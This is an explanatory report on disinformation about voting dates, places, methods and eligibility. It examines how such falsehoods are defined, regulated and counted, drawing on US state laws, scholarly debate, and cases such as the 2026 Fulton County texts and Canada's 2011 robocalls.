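# Disinformation about when, where and how to vote

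## What counts as disinformation about when, where and how to vote?

Disinformation about when, where and how to vote is election deception about the act of voting, and it need not mention candidates or policies. It gives people a wrong date, sends them to the wrong polling place, describes a way of voting that does not exist, or tells eligible voters that they may not vote. Georgetown Law's *Regulation of False, Misleading, or Intimidating Speech About Elections* gives an example from before the 2016 US presidential election, when social media posts told supporters of Hillary Clinton to skip the line and vote from home by text message. A text message is not a legal ballot, so anyone who followed the instruction and stayed home cast no vote.

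Lawmakers, social media companies and AI developers often treat disinformation about when, where and how to vote as the easiest kind of election falsehood to define, and therefore the safest to forbid. According to Georgetown Law, a government may regulate false speech about voting procedure even where it could not regulate a false statement about a candidate. The reasoning is appealing because an election has a date, and a statement about that date is right or wrong. But the claim that this kind of falsehood is the easiest to define needs to be tested against statutes, court rulings, platform records and the behavior of chatbots before anyone bases a rule on it.

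### Four parts of one definition

A procedural falsehood is a false statement of fact about voting dates or deadlines, where or how to vote, or who may vote.

False claims about dates and deadlines concern election day or the cut-offs around it, such as the last day to register or the hour by which a mailed ballot must arrive. For example, a text message might falsely announce that a town's election has moved from Tuesday to Thursday. False claims about place concern polling stations, early voting sites and drop boxes. A flyer might direct a neighborhood to a school gym where no election is being held. False claims about method concern what a voter must do to cast a ballot that counts. They include made-up requirements and made-up ways of voting, such as leaving a candidate's name in a comment on a post.

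In this report, an eligibility claim is a statement about who the law allows to vote. A caller might falsely tell a citizen that she can't vote because she has unpaid parking tickets. An eligibility claim can also do harm by assuring people that they may vote when they may not, since those who believe it and vote can be prosecuted. In the fall of 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against 50 people whom it accused of voting as noncitizens, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Many GOP states have imposed new voting rules this year* (2026).

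Laws and company rules cover much the same four parts. Movement Advancement Project's *Protections Against Election Disinformation* counts 12 states with laws explicitly aimed at election disinformation, and says such laws cover the time, place and manner of elections as well as voter eligibility. Google's published policy, as adapted for an experiment in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), refers to misleading voters about the "time, place, means, or eligibility requirements of voting."

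Because the definition requires a "statement of fact", it excludes complaints about the rules, such as calling a registration deadline unfair or saying that a county has opened too few polling places. It does include some falsehoods that give no instruction. In October 2026, a post circulating in Dallas County and several states claimed that any writing by a poll worker would disqualify a ballot. Texas law requires the signature that the post warned about, as the county's elections administrator explained in CBS News' *When are the 2026 midterm elections?* (2026). The post falls under method because it made a false statement about what counts as a valid ballot.

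### Disinformation and honest error

Disinformation is false information spread by someone who knows it is false and means to deceive. An honest error is misinformation, which the Carter Center's *Considerations for Coordination Among Verifiers of Election Information* (2020) defines as false information that people share without intending harm.

In 2020, affiliates of the Democratic Party shared a graphic with the wrong deadlines for requesting a mail ballot. Maryland's State Board of Elections and the national association of state election directors reported it. The Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition of research groups that tracked online falsehoods about that year's voting, described the errors as mistakes and alerted the Democratic National Committee. A party has little reason to make its own voters miss a deadline, so the errors were probably accidental. The same graphic would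 have been disinformation if an opponent had created it to mislead those voters.

The wording of a message is therefore not enough to show that it is disinformation. A reader can use the official calendar to establish that a deadline is wrong, but not whether the sender knew it was. A false message can also stop being disinformation when someone who believes it passes it on, such as a neighbor who shares an invented polling place to be helpful. State laws of the kind just described apply to people who knowingly spread a falsehood, so they don't cover the neighbor.

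If a voter asks a chatbot for the last day to register and it gives last year's date, the answer is a procedural falsehood. Like a neighbor's honest mistake, it is misinformation, because nobody, including the company that built the chatbot, chose the false date or meant to keep the voter from registering. If a person asks a chatbot to write a notice with a wrong date in order to keep people at home, that person is deceiving voters and using the chatbot to do it. A voter who misses the deadline is affected the same way in both cases, so a chatbot's accuracy matters even when nobody intends to deceive.

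### Who sets the rules and who publishes them

To call a statement about voting false, one must know which rule legally applies to a given voter on a given day. In the United States, that rule seldom comes from the national government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Role in U.S. Campaigns and Elections* (2025) explains that the Constitution leaves the "Times, Places and Manner" of congressional elections largely to the states, though Congress may step in. States also decide on voter eligibility and identification, according to the same report. The Constitution gives the president no role in supervising how congressional elections are run, according to *Who's in Charge of Congressional Elections?* from Harvard's Ash Center. Counties usually run the voting, and in some states cities or townships do. The country has more than 10,000 election jurisdictions, and no two states run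 elections in the same way, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Who is in charge of elections in my state?* (2025). The commission is a federal agency that advises election offices but cannot regulate them.

Voter registration deadlines differ widely by state, though federal law bars states from closing registration more than 30 days before an election. Movement Advancement Project's *Voter Registration Deadlines* lists 22 states and the District of Columbia as allowing registration on Election Day, six states with deadlines between one and 15 days before, and 22 with deadlines between 16 and 30 days before. The deadline can also depend on how a person registers. In Nevada, it is 28 days before the election by mail and Election Day online, but late online registrants must vote in person and show a Nevada or tribal ID, according to the state's listing with the U.S. Election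 Assistance Commission (2025).

Voting places and dates vary across the country. Most voters on Election Day must go to the polling place for their own precinct, the small district in which they live, but a growing number of jurisdictions use vote centers, where any voter in the jurisdiction can cast a ballot. Early in-person voting lasts from three to 46 days in the states that set a period for it. These facts come from *Helping America Vote* (2025), a guide by the National Conference of State Legislatures and the U.S. Election Assistance Commission.

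In Texas the right answer can depend on the individual voter. These were the rules for November 3, 2026, as CBS News reported them:

- A voter in a county that had joined the state's countywide polling program could use any participating location. A voter in a county outside the program had to use the assigned precinct.
- A 60-year-old could use a driver's license that had expired up to four years earlier. A 70-year-old could use one that had expired at any time.
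- A mail ballot without a postmark had to arrive by 7 p.m. on Election Day. One with a postmark showing that the voter had mailed it by then could generally arrive as late as 5 p.m. the next day.

Whether a statement about voting is accurate can depend on who acts on it. KSAT's *Texas election laws* (2026) explains that only some Texans could vote by mail, including people aged 65 or older, people whose illness or disability kept them from voting in person, and people away from the county throughout the voting period. Similarly, "You can vote anywhere in the county" was true for one Texan and false for another a few miles away.

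The rules also change between elections. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, counted 38 laws in 21 states that took effect for the 2026 midterms and made it harder to register, stay on the rolls or vote, according to El Cronista's *The rules for voting just changed*. It also counted 61 laws, passed in 32 states since the 2024 election, that made voting easier. New Hampshire stopped accepting student IDs at the polls, so a 2024 campus guide that told students to bring one was correct at the time but had become a procedural falsehood by 2026.

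Court decisions also affect these rules. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Watson v. Republican National Committee*, a challenge to a Mississippi law on late-arriving mail ballots. It held by five votes to four that federal law sets no deadline for receiving them (Ohio State University, *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Mississippi Law Permitting Counting of Mail-In Ballots*, 2026). Mississippi could keep counting ballots with an Election Day postmark that arrived up to five business days later (Voting Rights Lab, *Supreme Court Upholds Ballot Postmark Grace Period Laws*, 2026). Ohio had abolished its own four-day grace period, so a ballot mailed on time but delivered two days after Election Day could count in Mississippi but not in Ohio.

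Proposals that never became law also cause confusion. The Los Angeles Times reported that President Trump pressed Congress for a proof-of-citizenship law and signed an executive order seeking a national voter ID requirement, and that neither took effect in time for the midterms. A post in October 2026 saying that every American now had to prove citizenship to vote would have been false. But El Cronista listed South Dakota and Utah as states where new registrants who did not show proof of citizenship, such as a passport or birth certificate, could vote only in federal races.

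Voters can look up most of this information. State election offices publish statewide rules and deadlines, and county offices publish polling places and opening hours. The federal commission keeps a page of official information for each state, and *Helping America Vote* refers readers to state or local officials for the rules in a particular jurisdiction. On election day, however, official information can lag behind events. According to *Elections Best Practices Guide Part 1* (2023), false reports about a closed polling place or a requirement to use a blue pen may concern a single neighborhood and can be hard or impossible to check in time for voters to act.

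### Other kinds of election falsehood

Falsehoods about voting procedures are one type of election disinformation. The best-known classification of such disinformation comes from the 2020 election. Four research organizations, including the Stanford Internet Observatory and the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, formed the Election Integrity Partnership 100 days before the vote, according to its report *The Long Fuse* (2021). The partnership's *Evaluating Platform Election-Related Speech Policies* (2020) sorted election content into four categories to compare the rules of 15 social media platforms.

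Procedural interference is misleading information about election procedures, such as how to sign a mail ballot or which day to vote. Participation interference is content that frightens or discourages people from taking part. It includes claims that voting will bring bad consequences such as arrest or debt collection (deterrence claims), as well as milder discouragement such as a false report of long lines. Fraud, in this scheme, means urging people to cheat, for example by buying votes or destroying ballots. Delegitimization of election results means using false or misleading claims to make an outcome look illegitimate.

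The table sets invented messages beside these categories.

| Kind of message | Invented example | Category in the 2020 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural falsehood | "Voting here has moved to Thursday." | Procedural interference |
| Threat or deterrence claim | "Police will arrest anyone at the polls who owes a fine." | Participation interference |
| Call to cheat | "Vote a second time under your brother's name." | Fraud |
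| False claim of fraud | "Workers burned a thousand ballots last night." | Delegitimization |
| False claim about results | "Our candidate won, and the official count is fake." | Delegitimization |
| Lie about a candidate | "The mayor has a conviction for theft." | None |

The label "fraud" is easy to misread, because false claims that fraud took place normally belong under "delegitimization". In 2020, the researchers blurred this distinction themselves when they included allegations that pets had received ballots among their examples of "fraud". *Platform Policy Analysis 2022* (Schroeder, Giles and colleagues, 2022) renamed the category "solicitation of fraud or other election-related misconduct" and added a fifth category for threats against election staff.

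The Election Integrity Partnership's scheme leaves out lies about candidates because the Partnership covered only how elections run. *Systemic Risk in Digital Services* (2024), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, similarly separates information about the process of voting from information that helps people choose whom to vote for. False claims of fraud fall on the process side, alongside wrong dates, although they contain no voting instructions. They were also far more prominent in the Partnership's work. The Partnership found that 72% of the reports its analysts processed in 2020 concerned delegitimization.

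The researchers thought delegitimization was the hardest of their categories to police because it would require "judgment calls" more than areas "that can be more clearly delineated." That supports the view that procedural falsehoods are easy to define, but claims about eligibility are harder to classify than claims about dates. The Partnership's definition of procedural interference does not mention who may vote, and *New Election, Same Old Story* (2026) lists noncitizen voters among the stock themes of fraud rumors. "Noncitizens may vote for Congress" is a false claim about eligibility, while "Noncitizens decided the last election" is a false claim of fraud. A post saying "this county lets noncitizens vote for Congress" could be either a false statement of the rule or an accusation that officials are breaking it.

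## Why is it easier to define than other election falsehoods?

Legal scholars tend to agree about false voting instructions even when they disagree about other election lies. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who opposes most laws against campaign lies, wrote in *When Are Lies Constitutionally Protected?* (2022) that lies about the when, where, how and who of elections "can generally be narrowly defined and tend to be easily verifiable."

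There are six reasons to treat these lies separately from other election falsehoods. Two concern definition: an official answer exists before the election, and most answers are yes or no. The other four concern whether a ban is safe and worth having: the answer favors no party, a false date adds nothing to political debate, a correction after the polls close comes too late, and the lie stops voters from acting on a choice they have already made. Each reason needs to be tested separately, because a falsehood can be easy to define and still be a bad thing to ban.

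### Testing the six reasons

A state sets its election date in law before anyone votes, so anyone can check a message about the date against the calendar. Officials have little room to be mistaken about the date because they set it themselves, whereas an investigator has to find out whether a mayor took money. This reason is weaker when rules are settled late, as happened in 2026 with Mississippi's grace period for mail ballots.

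Most questions about voting procedure also have short answers. "The polls close at 7 p.m." is either right or wrong. Volokh noted in *Could Lies About "Election Procedures" Generally Be Punished?*, an earlier draft on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that some messages are harder to classify. Minnesota once argued that "Please I.D. Me" buttons would confuse voters about whether they needed photo identification, although the phrase contains no claim about the law. Volokh also gave an example of a checkable falsehood that the law protects, the claim in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that police had arrested Martin Luther King Jr. seven times. The Supreme Court treated it as criticism of government that could not be punished.

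The election date is the same for supporters of every party, so a court can call a message wrong without taking sides. But the people who spread false dates and methods often favor one side, so prosecuting them can look partisan even when the correct answer is neutral. Federal prosecutors charged Douglass Mackey over the 2016 posts that told Clinton supporters to vote by text, which were aimed at one party's voters, according to Protect Democracy's *Mackey amicus brief* (2024). Eligibility claims are also harder to judge neutrally, because legislators fight along party lines over who may vote and what proof they must bring.

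In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military honors. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, but he accepted that false statements about history or science can be valuable, because people understand the truth better after refuting them. Refuting a wrong election date teaches people only the correct date. A message telling the other party to vote on Wednesday may be satire that no reader believes, though, and Volokh expected disputes over which messages are obvious jokes.

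Timing matters because a person who turns up on Wednesday for a Tuesday election has lost the chance to vote, and no correction can restore it. Volokh added that tricksters have a reason to wait until the last days, since voters would forget a false closing time they heard a month earlier. Lies about candidates often come late too, and voters who learn afterward that an accusation was false cannot vote again either. But a candidate has an opponent or a campaign staff watching for false claims and ready to answer them, while a text message sent to one neighborhood may reach nobody who can correct it before the polls close. A false registration deadline that circulates in August is less urgent because officials still have weeks to respond.

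The last reason is that a false voting date can stop people who have already decided to vote from casting a ballot that counts, without giving them any reason to change their minds. A false accusation against a candidate works by persuasion, and voters who believe it still cast valid ballots. *Election Lies* (Shanor, 2025) explains this difference in terms of reliance, which means that a listener believes a false statement and is harmed by acting on it. Georgetown Law reported that the trial judge in Mackey's case similarly distinguished access to the ballot from the substance of what is on it.

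The best argument for a ban is that these lies stop people from carrying out a decision to vote, a loss that does not depend on anyone's political views. The argument does not fit every case. Someone who had never thought of voting might be falsely told that people with old criminal convictions are not allowed to vote. That person had made no decision that the lie could thwart, but has still lost an opportunity that the law gave them.

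### Four statements compared

The table applies the six reasons to four statements, assuming that the election is on a Tuesday.

| Reason | "The election is on Wednesday" | "The candidate took bribes" | "The last election was stolen" | "Mail voting is unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official answer exists before the vote | Yes | Rarely | Yes, but the claim disputes it | No |
| The answer is yes or no | Yes | Yes, but often hard to prove | Only for specific allegations | No |
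| The answer favors no party | Yes | No | No | Seldom |
| The falsehood adds nothing to debate | Yes, unless it is a joke | No | No | No |
| Correction after the polls close is too late | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| It defeats a choice already made | Yes | No | No | Seldom |

"The candidate took bribes" is a factual claim that can in principle be proved true or false, but it may be hard to settle before the election. An investigation can take years, and the lack of a conviction does not prove that the accusation is false. American law leaves most such claims to defamation suits. As Shanor explained, a public figure can win one only by proving "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

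Scholars disagree about whether the law may punish false claims that the last election was stolen. Shanor called the time, place and qualifications for voting the "inputs" of an election and its results the "outputs", and argued that the law may punish deliberate lies about either. On this view, a democracy cannot transfer power peacefully unless people share basic facts about who won. Justice Everywhere's *Free Speech for Political Campaign Lies?* reported that nearly 30% of Americans, including about two thirds of Republicans, thought the 2020 presidential election was stolen.

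Volokh took the opposite view, arguing that disputes about election fraud may need continuing argument, as scientific disputes do, because people have little reason to trust a conclusion that nobody was free to challenge. He added that election agencies have the money and the motive to answer accusations against them. Richard Hasen, a US election law scholar, called the question a close one in 2021. In his 2022 book *Cheap Speech*, which Shanor quoted, Hasen wrote that stolen-election claims do not directly stop anyone from voting and that a broad ban could deter debate about elections that really are in dispute.

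Shanor makes a stronger case about harm than about definition. A false statement of the certified vote total is as easy to check as a wrong date. The claim that an election was "stolen" is much vaguer. It can refer to forged ballots, altered machines or a rule change the speaker considers illegal, and the officials who say whether it is true are often the people the speaker accuses.

"Mail voting is unsafe" is even vaguer. The speaker may mean that thieves take ballots from mailboxes, that the post is slow or that fraud is common. Evidence can inform each of these claims, but how much risk makes a system unsafe is a matter of judgment, which legislators have to debate when they decide who may vote by mail. A more specific version, such as "The county will not count mail ballots this year", can be a procedural falsehood because it makes a checkable claim about method. The ACLU of Michigan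 described a set of automated calls as lies to Black voters about the legal consequences of voting by mail, so the calls count as deterrence claims rather than general criticism of the system.

### A working test

The common elements of state laws and platform rules can be combined into a four-part test. The test is a synthesis, and no legislature or company uses exactly these words. A statement is disinformation about voting procedure if:

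1. it makes a factual claim about casting a vote that counts, including who may cast one;
2. the claim contradicts the rule in force for its audience, meaning the rule that legally applies to those voters on that day;
3. the speaker knows that the claim is false; and
4. the speaker means to make people lose their vote.

The parts of the definition come from statutes like Minnesota's and Virginia's. The Minnesota Legislature's *Intimidation and Interference with the Voting Process; Penalties* prohibits people from transmitting information within 60 days of an election if they know it is materially false and intend to use it to impede or prevent another person from voting. The Code of Virginia's *Communication of false information to registered voter* also requires that the person know the information is false and intend to impede the voter.

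Minnesota gives examples of the subjects covered, including the time, place or manner of an election and voter eligibility, and leaves the list open. Virginia has a closed list, which covers the date, time and place of the election, the voter's precinct, polling place and registration status, and the location of certain election offices. A false claim that people can vote by text message would fall under "manner" in Minnesota, but it is not plainly on Virginia's list. A closed list gives speakers clearer warning, but it may not cover a deception that its drafters did not foresee.

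Platform rules mainly help with the first part of the test. Google's policy on misleading voters, for example, lists subjects similar to Minnesota's. The Michigan Supreme Court reached a similar combination when it interpreted that state's voter intimidation law in 2024. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *Michigan Supreme Court Rules State Correctly Applied Election Law* (2024), the law covers intentional false speech about voting requirements or procedures that is meant to deter or influence a vote. "Influence" is broader than the fourth part of the test, because a person can influence a vote without causing anyone to lose their vote.

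The fourth part also leaves out falsely telling noncitizens that they are allowed to vote, because this does not take a lawful vote away from anyone. A legislature that wanted to cover this would have to add an intention to cause illegal voting.

### What the text can show

A reader can judge the first two parts of the test from the text of a message if they have the current rules and know where the audience votes. The need to know where the audience votes is easy to overlook. For example, "You can vote anywhere in the county" may be true in only some Texas counties, and the text doesn't show which county its audience lives in.

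The last two parts require evidence about the sender. If someone sends out a false election date, a private message discussing the plan would be strong evidence, as would an earlier post in which the sender gave the correct date. Sending the false date only to a rival's supporters suggests that the sender meant to keep them from voting. Leaving it online after an official has corrected it suggests that the sender knows it is false, though they may not have seen the correction.

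The mistaken graphic that Democratic Party affiliates shared in 2020 met the first two parts of the test but probably neither of the others. A platform could remove it because it was false, but a prosecutor would have had no case under a law like Virginia's. The category is easy to define by what a statement says. Once the definition includes the speaker's state of mind, a case is about as hard to prove as other kinds of fraud.

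Without the last two parts of the definition, a law would punish every false statement about voting procedure, and a volunteer who misread a deadline would be committing a crime. Ardia and Ringel (2022), in *First Amendment Limits on State Laws Targeting Election Misinformation*, reviewed more than 125 state statutes on election speech and concluded that courts would probably strike down those that impose liability regardless of what the speaker knew or intended.

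### Hasen's case for a narrow ban

In *A Constitutional Right to Lie in Campaigns and Elections?* (2013), written after the *Alvarez* decision, Hasen argued that courts should strike down most broad state bans on false campaign speech but uphold a narrow law against false statements about the mechanics of voting, such as the date and time.

Hasen's proposal is narrow in three ways. It covers false statements, not merely misleading ones. It requires actual malice, so an honest mistake is not enough. And the evidence must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases. The proposal is broader than the working test in one respect, because actual malice includes reckless disregard for the truth, while the test requires knowing that the statement is false. In a passage that Shanor quoted, Hasen wrote that the case for constitutionality is strongest for a law targeting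 false speech "aimed at disenfranchising voters", which corresponds to the test's fourth part.

The same article also considers a judicial candidate whose poster falsely says that she is already a judge. Her claim is about as easy to check as an election date, but Hasen thought courts would probably decide that the risks of punishing it outweighed the benefits, since rivals and reporters can answer it. That suggests his argument does not depend mainly on how easy a claim is to check. The judicial candidate misleads people about how to use their votes, whereas a false date keeps them from voting at all. Claims to hold an office can also be ambiguous. Volokh described a 1969 Oregon case in which the court found the slogan "Return a proven leader" too ambiguous to be a false claim of incumbency, because the candidate had earlier served as county sheriff.

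Hasen later named this distinction in a 2021 post excerpted on the Election Law Blog, separating false election speech, which concerns how elections run, from false campaign speech. Hasen argued that Congress or the states may ban only false election speech, and that government may also require social media companies to remove it. A removal requirement goes well beyond punishing a speaker after a trial, because a company deciding what to remove will usually have the text and little evidence of what the speaker knew.

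Hasen made this argument in a brief filed in Mackey's appeal. According to Protect Democracy's summary, the brief traced lawsuits over the right to vote back to England in 1703 to show that judges have long treated deliberately depriving someone of a vote as an injury. The appeals court overturned Mackey's conviction in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conviction for Twitter Disinformation Scheme Undone on Appeal* (2025). The ruling did not settle whether the Constitution protects such posts.

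### Should officials judge what is true?

The main objection to laws against election lies is that they let the government decide what is true in politics. In *State False Statement Laws*, Nese and Mancil (2014) argued that 17 states' laws on false statements about candidates and officials made government the "truth police". They wrote that such laws can let regulators with party loyalties rule on their opponents' speech, and that a complaint can damage a speaker even if the regulators later dismiss it.

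In 2010 the anti-abortion group Susan B. Anthony List planned to advertise that Ohio congressman Steven Driehaus had voted for publicly funded abortion, because he had voted for the Affordable Care Act. Whether this was true depended on a disputed reading of a long law. Driehaus threatened legal action against a billboard owner and complained to the state elections commission, then demanded testimony and internal communications from the group. Another group decided against running similar advertisements because it feared the commission.

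An older example is the case of Thomas Cooper, whom a jury convicted under the Sedition Act of 1798 for criticizing President John Adams. In Volokh's account, the judge readily treated opinions as lies. Cooper had written that the government was borrowing at high interest "in time of peace", and the judge told the jury this was false because the country was not really at peace. The United States was then in an undeclared conflict with France that Adams later called a "half War".

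Supporters of a narrow ban reply that a judge can decide whether an election is on Tuesday without interpreting the Affordable Care Act or deciding what counts as a war. A brief that Volokh signed in Mackey's case, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *VP Candidate Tim Walz on "There's No Guarantee to Free Speech"*, argued that easily verifiable facts leave less room for disputes over interpretation, and so for selective prosecution. Even some opponents of wider laws accept a narrow ban. A Cato Institute commentary compared official efforts against disinformation to George Orwell's Ministry of Truth, but said "most of us can live with" a ban on intentionally giving voters the wrong time or place. The ACLU of Michigan supported punishing the lies in the robocall case, but urged the court to write a ruling that nobody could use against ordinary campaign speech.

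The reply is convincing for dates and polling places, but less so where officials and voters disagree about what the law requires. Suppose a court has just ruled on whether people with certain convictions may vote, and a campaign group reads the ruling more generously than the state does. If the state could treat its own reading as the truth, it could prosecute the group for disagreeing. The working test therefore compares a statement with the rule that legally applies, not with what an official has announced. A group that sincerely believes its reading would also lack the knowledge the test requires.

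That protection depends on officials judging sincerity fairly. Volokh warned that they find this hard, especially when the speaker holds beliefs they strongly condemn, and that the risk of error can frighten honest people into silence. A narrow law leaves fewer disputed cases, most of which will be about who may vote.

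## How common is it, and does it stop people from voting?

False claims about when, where and how to vote make up a minority of the election falsehoods researchers have counted, and nobody has a reliable figure for how many people they have stopped from voting. In the fullest count, from the 2020 US election, about one case in five concerned voting procedure. The best-documented attempt to misdirect voters is a set of phone calls during Canada's 2011 federal election. A Canadian court found no evidence that the calls had kept people from voting, but two researchers estimated that the calls had kept thousands at home.

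### The 2020 count

The Election Integrity Partnership opened a "ticket" for each false or misleading story that its analysts or outside partners reported. It processed 639 relevant tickets between September 3 and November 19, 2020. Two people classified each ticket, and a third settled any differences. They put 72% of the tickets (about 460) under delegitimization, which covers stories that cast doubt on the result, 21% (about 134) under procedural interference, and 15% under participation interference. The shares add up to more than 100% because a ticket could fall into several categories.

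The procedural stories also tended to spread less widely. The analysts roughly estimated each story's reach from engagements such as likes and shares.

| Category | Share of all tickets | More than 100,000 engagements | 1,000 to 100,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegitimization | 72% | 15% | 49% | 35% |
| Procedural interference | 21% | 11% | 36% | 50% |
| Participation interference | 15% | 16% | 40% | 43% |

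Reach is a poor guide to the harm a false claim about when, where or how to vote can do. A post in a neighborhood group that gives the wrong polling place may get only 300 engagements, but most of the people who see it may vote in that precinct. A post about forged ballots with the same engagement will hardly change what the country believes about the result.

The 21% figure also depends on when and where the partnership looked. Its count ran for 16 days after Election Day, when a false polling place could no longer keep anyone from voting but claims of a stolen election were increasing. A count that stopped when the polls closed would probably have shown a larger procedural share. The analysts found most of their cases on Twitter and Facebook, partly because those sites were easy to search, and they warned that their data probably understated falsehoods in languages other than English. Phone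 calls and text messages leave no public trace for researchers to search.

The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that passed on reports from state and local election officials, filed 16% of the tickets. Its tickets were more likely than the rest to concern how to vote and how officials count ballots. Officials can learn of messages that researchers watching social media never see, because a voter who gets a strange text about a polling place may well call the county.

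The figure may also miss some false claims about eligibility. The partnership recorded claims about illegal voting in 27% of its tickets, but that share does not separate false statements about who may vote from accusations that ineligible people had voted. Even allowing generously for these gaps, false claims about the result were much more common in 2020 than false voting instructions.

### Incidents since 2024

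The partnership stopped its work after the 2022 election. The evidence from 2024 to 2026 is mainly individual incidents, which show that falsehoods about voting procedures continue but not what share of election falsehoods they make up.

Some of these incidents were clearly deceptive. On Election Day in 2024, the FBI warned of a fabricated video that carried its name and insignia and urged Americans to "vote remotely" because of a terror threat at the polls, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Election Day in Georgia going smoothly despite hoax threats*. Anyone who believed the video had two reasons to stay away from a polling place, the supposed threat and an invented way to vote without going there.

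The motive is less clear in other cases. In Dallas County in 2024, some people received a text just after voting early that included their home address and suggested they might not have voted. FOX 4's *Suspicious text message sent to some Dallas County voters after leaving polls* (2024) considered two plausible explanations, a scam to obtain personal information or a clumsy campaign to raise turnout. Nine of the 2020 tickets were about phishing, in which a sender poses as a trusted organization to steal personal details and doesn't care whether the recipient votes. One described an email to Arizona voters that impersonated the U.S. Election Assistance Commission and linked to a fake state voting website with a form asking for Social Security numbers.

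In October 2026, signs in Decatur, Georgia, encouraged people to vote early through November 30. Early voting ended on October 30, and Election Day was November 3. A resident took down four of the signs, and DeKalb County's election office said it had nothing to do with them, according to CBS News' *Inaccurate early voting signs create concern among DeKalb County residents* (2026). Nobody knew who had put them up or why. On one sign, someone seemed to have crossed out the zero, which would change the date to November 3. That looks more like an attempt to fix a mistake than part of a plan to mislead, although November 3 was also too late for early voting.

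### The Fulton County texts

On Election Day, November 3, 2026, some voters in Fulton County, Georgia, received text messages claiming that their polling places had changed. Fulton is the state's most populous county and includes most of Atlanta. In a warning posted on social media the same day, the county said it had not sent the messages and told voters to check their polling place on the state's My Voter page or call a county phone number. Townhall's *Here We Go Again* (2026) reproduced the warning.

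Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, also directed voters to the My Voter page. He said that "a few voters" had reported misleading texts that day, according to 95.5 WSB's *Brad Raffensperger warns about misleading text messages targeting voters* (2026). The station published his warning at 4:38 p.m., less than two and a half hours before Georgia's polls normally close.

A voter had good reason to take such a text seriously. Fulton County runs a real alert service that sends polling place changes by text and email, according to its page *Registration and Elections Email and Text Notifications*. UA.News' *Americans Are Receiving Fake Messages About Changes to Polling Places* (2026), which summarized CNN's coverage, reported that Florida had also relocated nearly two dozen polling places that day because of flooding.

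The Election Day reports left the most important questions unanswered. Authorities did not say who had sent the texts or how many people had received them. Election watchdogs told the Associated Press that they did not know whether the sender meant to deceive anyone, according to *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting*. Townhall relayed a USA Today report that the messages had confused some voters, but those voters may still have voted. Someone who drove to the wrong school, for example, could lose half an hour and still vote at the right one.

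Some people guessed at the motive. One social media user, whose post Townhall reproduced, called the texts targeted vote suppression and pointed out that Fulton has more Black residents than any other county in Georgia. Choosing recipients by race would be serious, but nobody had published a list of recipients that could confirm it or rule it out. A campaign using an old list of polling places could also have sent wrong directions by mistake.

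The texts gave false information about voting procedures, but nobody can say whether they were disinformation without knowing who sent them. The reports do not show that the texts stopped anyone from voting.

### The Canadian robocalls of 2011

The evidence from Canada is much better, because investigators and courts spent years on the case. According to VoxEU's *Misinformation and elections*, the Conservative Party won the federal election of May 2, 2011 with a narrow majority, its first in 18 years. Voters later complained that phone calls before the election had given them false information about their polling stations. The press called these "robocalls" because many were automated.

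The clearest case was in Guelph, Ontario. On the morning of the election, about 6,700 automated calls went out to voters there with a recorded message that their polling station had moved. The caller claimed to be from Elections Canada, the national election agency. In 2014 an Ontario judge convicted Michael Sona, who had worked on the local Conservative campaign, of trying to prevent people from voting and sentenced him to nine months in jail. The offense covers attempts, so prosecutors did not have to prove how many people had stayed home. The Liberal candidate, whose likely supporters were among the targets, won the seat anyway.

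Voters in six other ridings (electoral districts) asked the Federal Court to annul their results. In *McEwing v. Canada*, decided on May 23, 2013, the court found fraud in all six but left the elected members in their seats (Des Granges, 2013, *Robocalls Raise Concern Over Charter Right to Vote*). The judge concluded that people with access to a political party's voter database had run a coordinated campaign of misleading calls. The data probably came from the Conservative Party, according to Goldblatt Partners' *Court finds evidence of voter suppression in 2011 Federal Election* (2013), but the judge did not find that the party or its candidates had taken part.

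In the Federal Court case *McEwing c. Canada* (2013), voters argued that a court could annul a result if fraud cast doubt on who had won or on the integrity of the election. According to the official summary of the decision, there was no evidence that the attempt to suppress votes had succeeded, and the fraud did not call the integrity of the elections into question.

The court ruled against the voters because they could not prove that enough people had missed their chance to vote to put the winner in doubt. The calls may still have had an effect, but the case shows how hard that is to prove, even when a court accepts that the fraud took place.

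### An estimate of lost turnout

Anke Kessler, an economist at Simon Fraser University, and Tom Cornwall of the University of British Columbia used election returns to try to measure the effect on turnout. Their 2012 discussion paper, *Does Misinformation Demobilize the Electorate*, covers 27 ridings where people had reported improper calls by February 26, 2012. They did not know who had received a call, so they compared turnout at individual polling stations in 2011 with turnout in the previous election, in 2008.

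They reasoned that a campaign trying to help the Conservatives would call people who supported other parties. If the calls worked, they should have lowered turnout most at stations where those people lived, and the pattern should have been stronger in the 27 ridings than elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose that in ordinary ridings, turnout grew by one percentage point less at opposition-leaning stations than at Conservative-leaning ones. If the gap was four points in ridings with reported calls, the extra three points could be the effect of the calls. The actual comparison works the same way, and it removes the effect of anything that changed turnout equally across a riding, such as bad weather or a dull local race.

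Kessler and Cornwall estimated that turnout in the ridings with reported calls was on average three percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. That is about 2,500 registered voters in a typical riding, enough to decide a close race.

There are several reasons to doubt the size of that estimate:

- The researchers identified ridings by allegations, not confirmed calls. The university's own announcement, *Alleged robo-calling may have significantly impacted voting* (2012), said that the calls could have influenced turnout "if the phenomenon did occur".
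- Some of the reported calls contained no false instructions. They were harassing calls that claimed to come from a particular candidate, and they might have put people off voting for a different reason.
- Whoever made the calls did not choose ridings at random. Support for the Liberal Party fell sharply across Canada in 2011, and discouraged Liberals may have stayed home in greater numbers in some ridings than in others, with or without a call.

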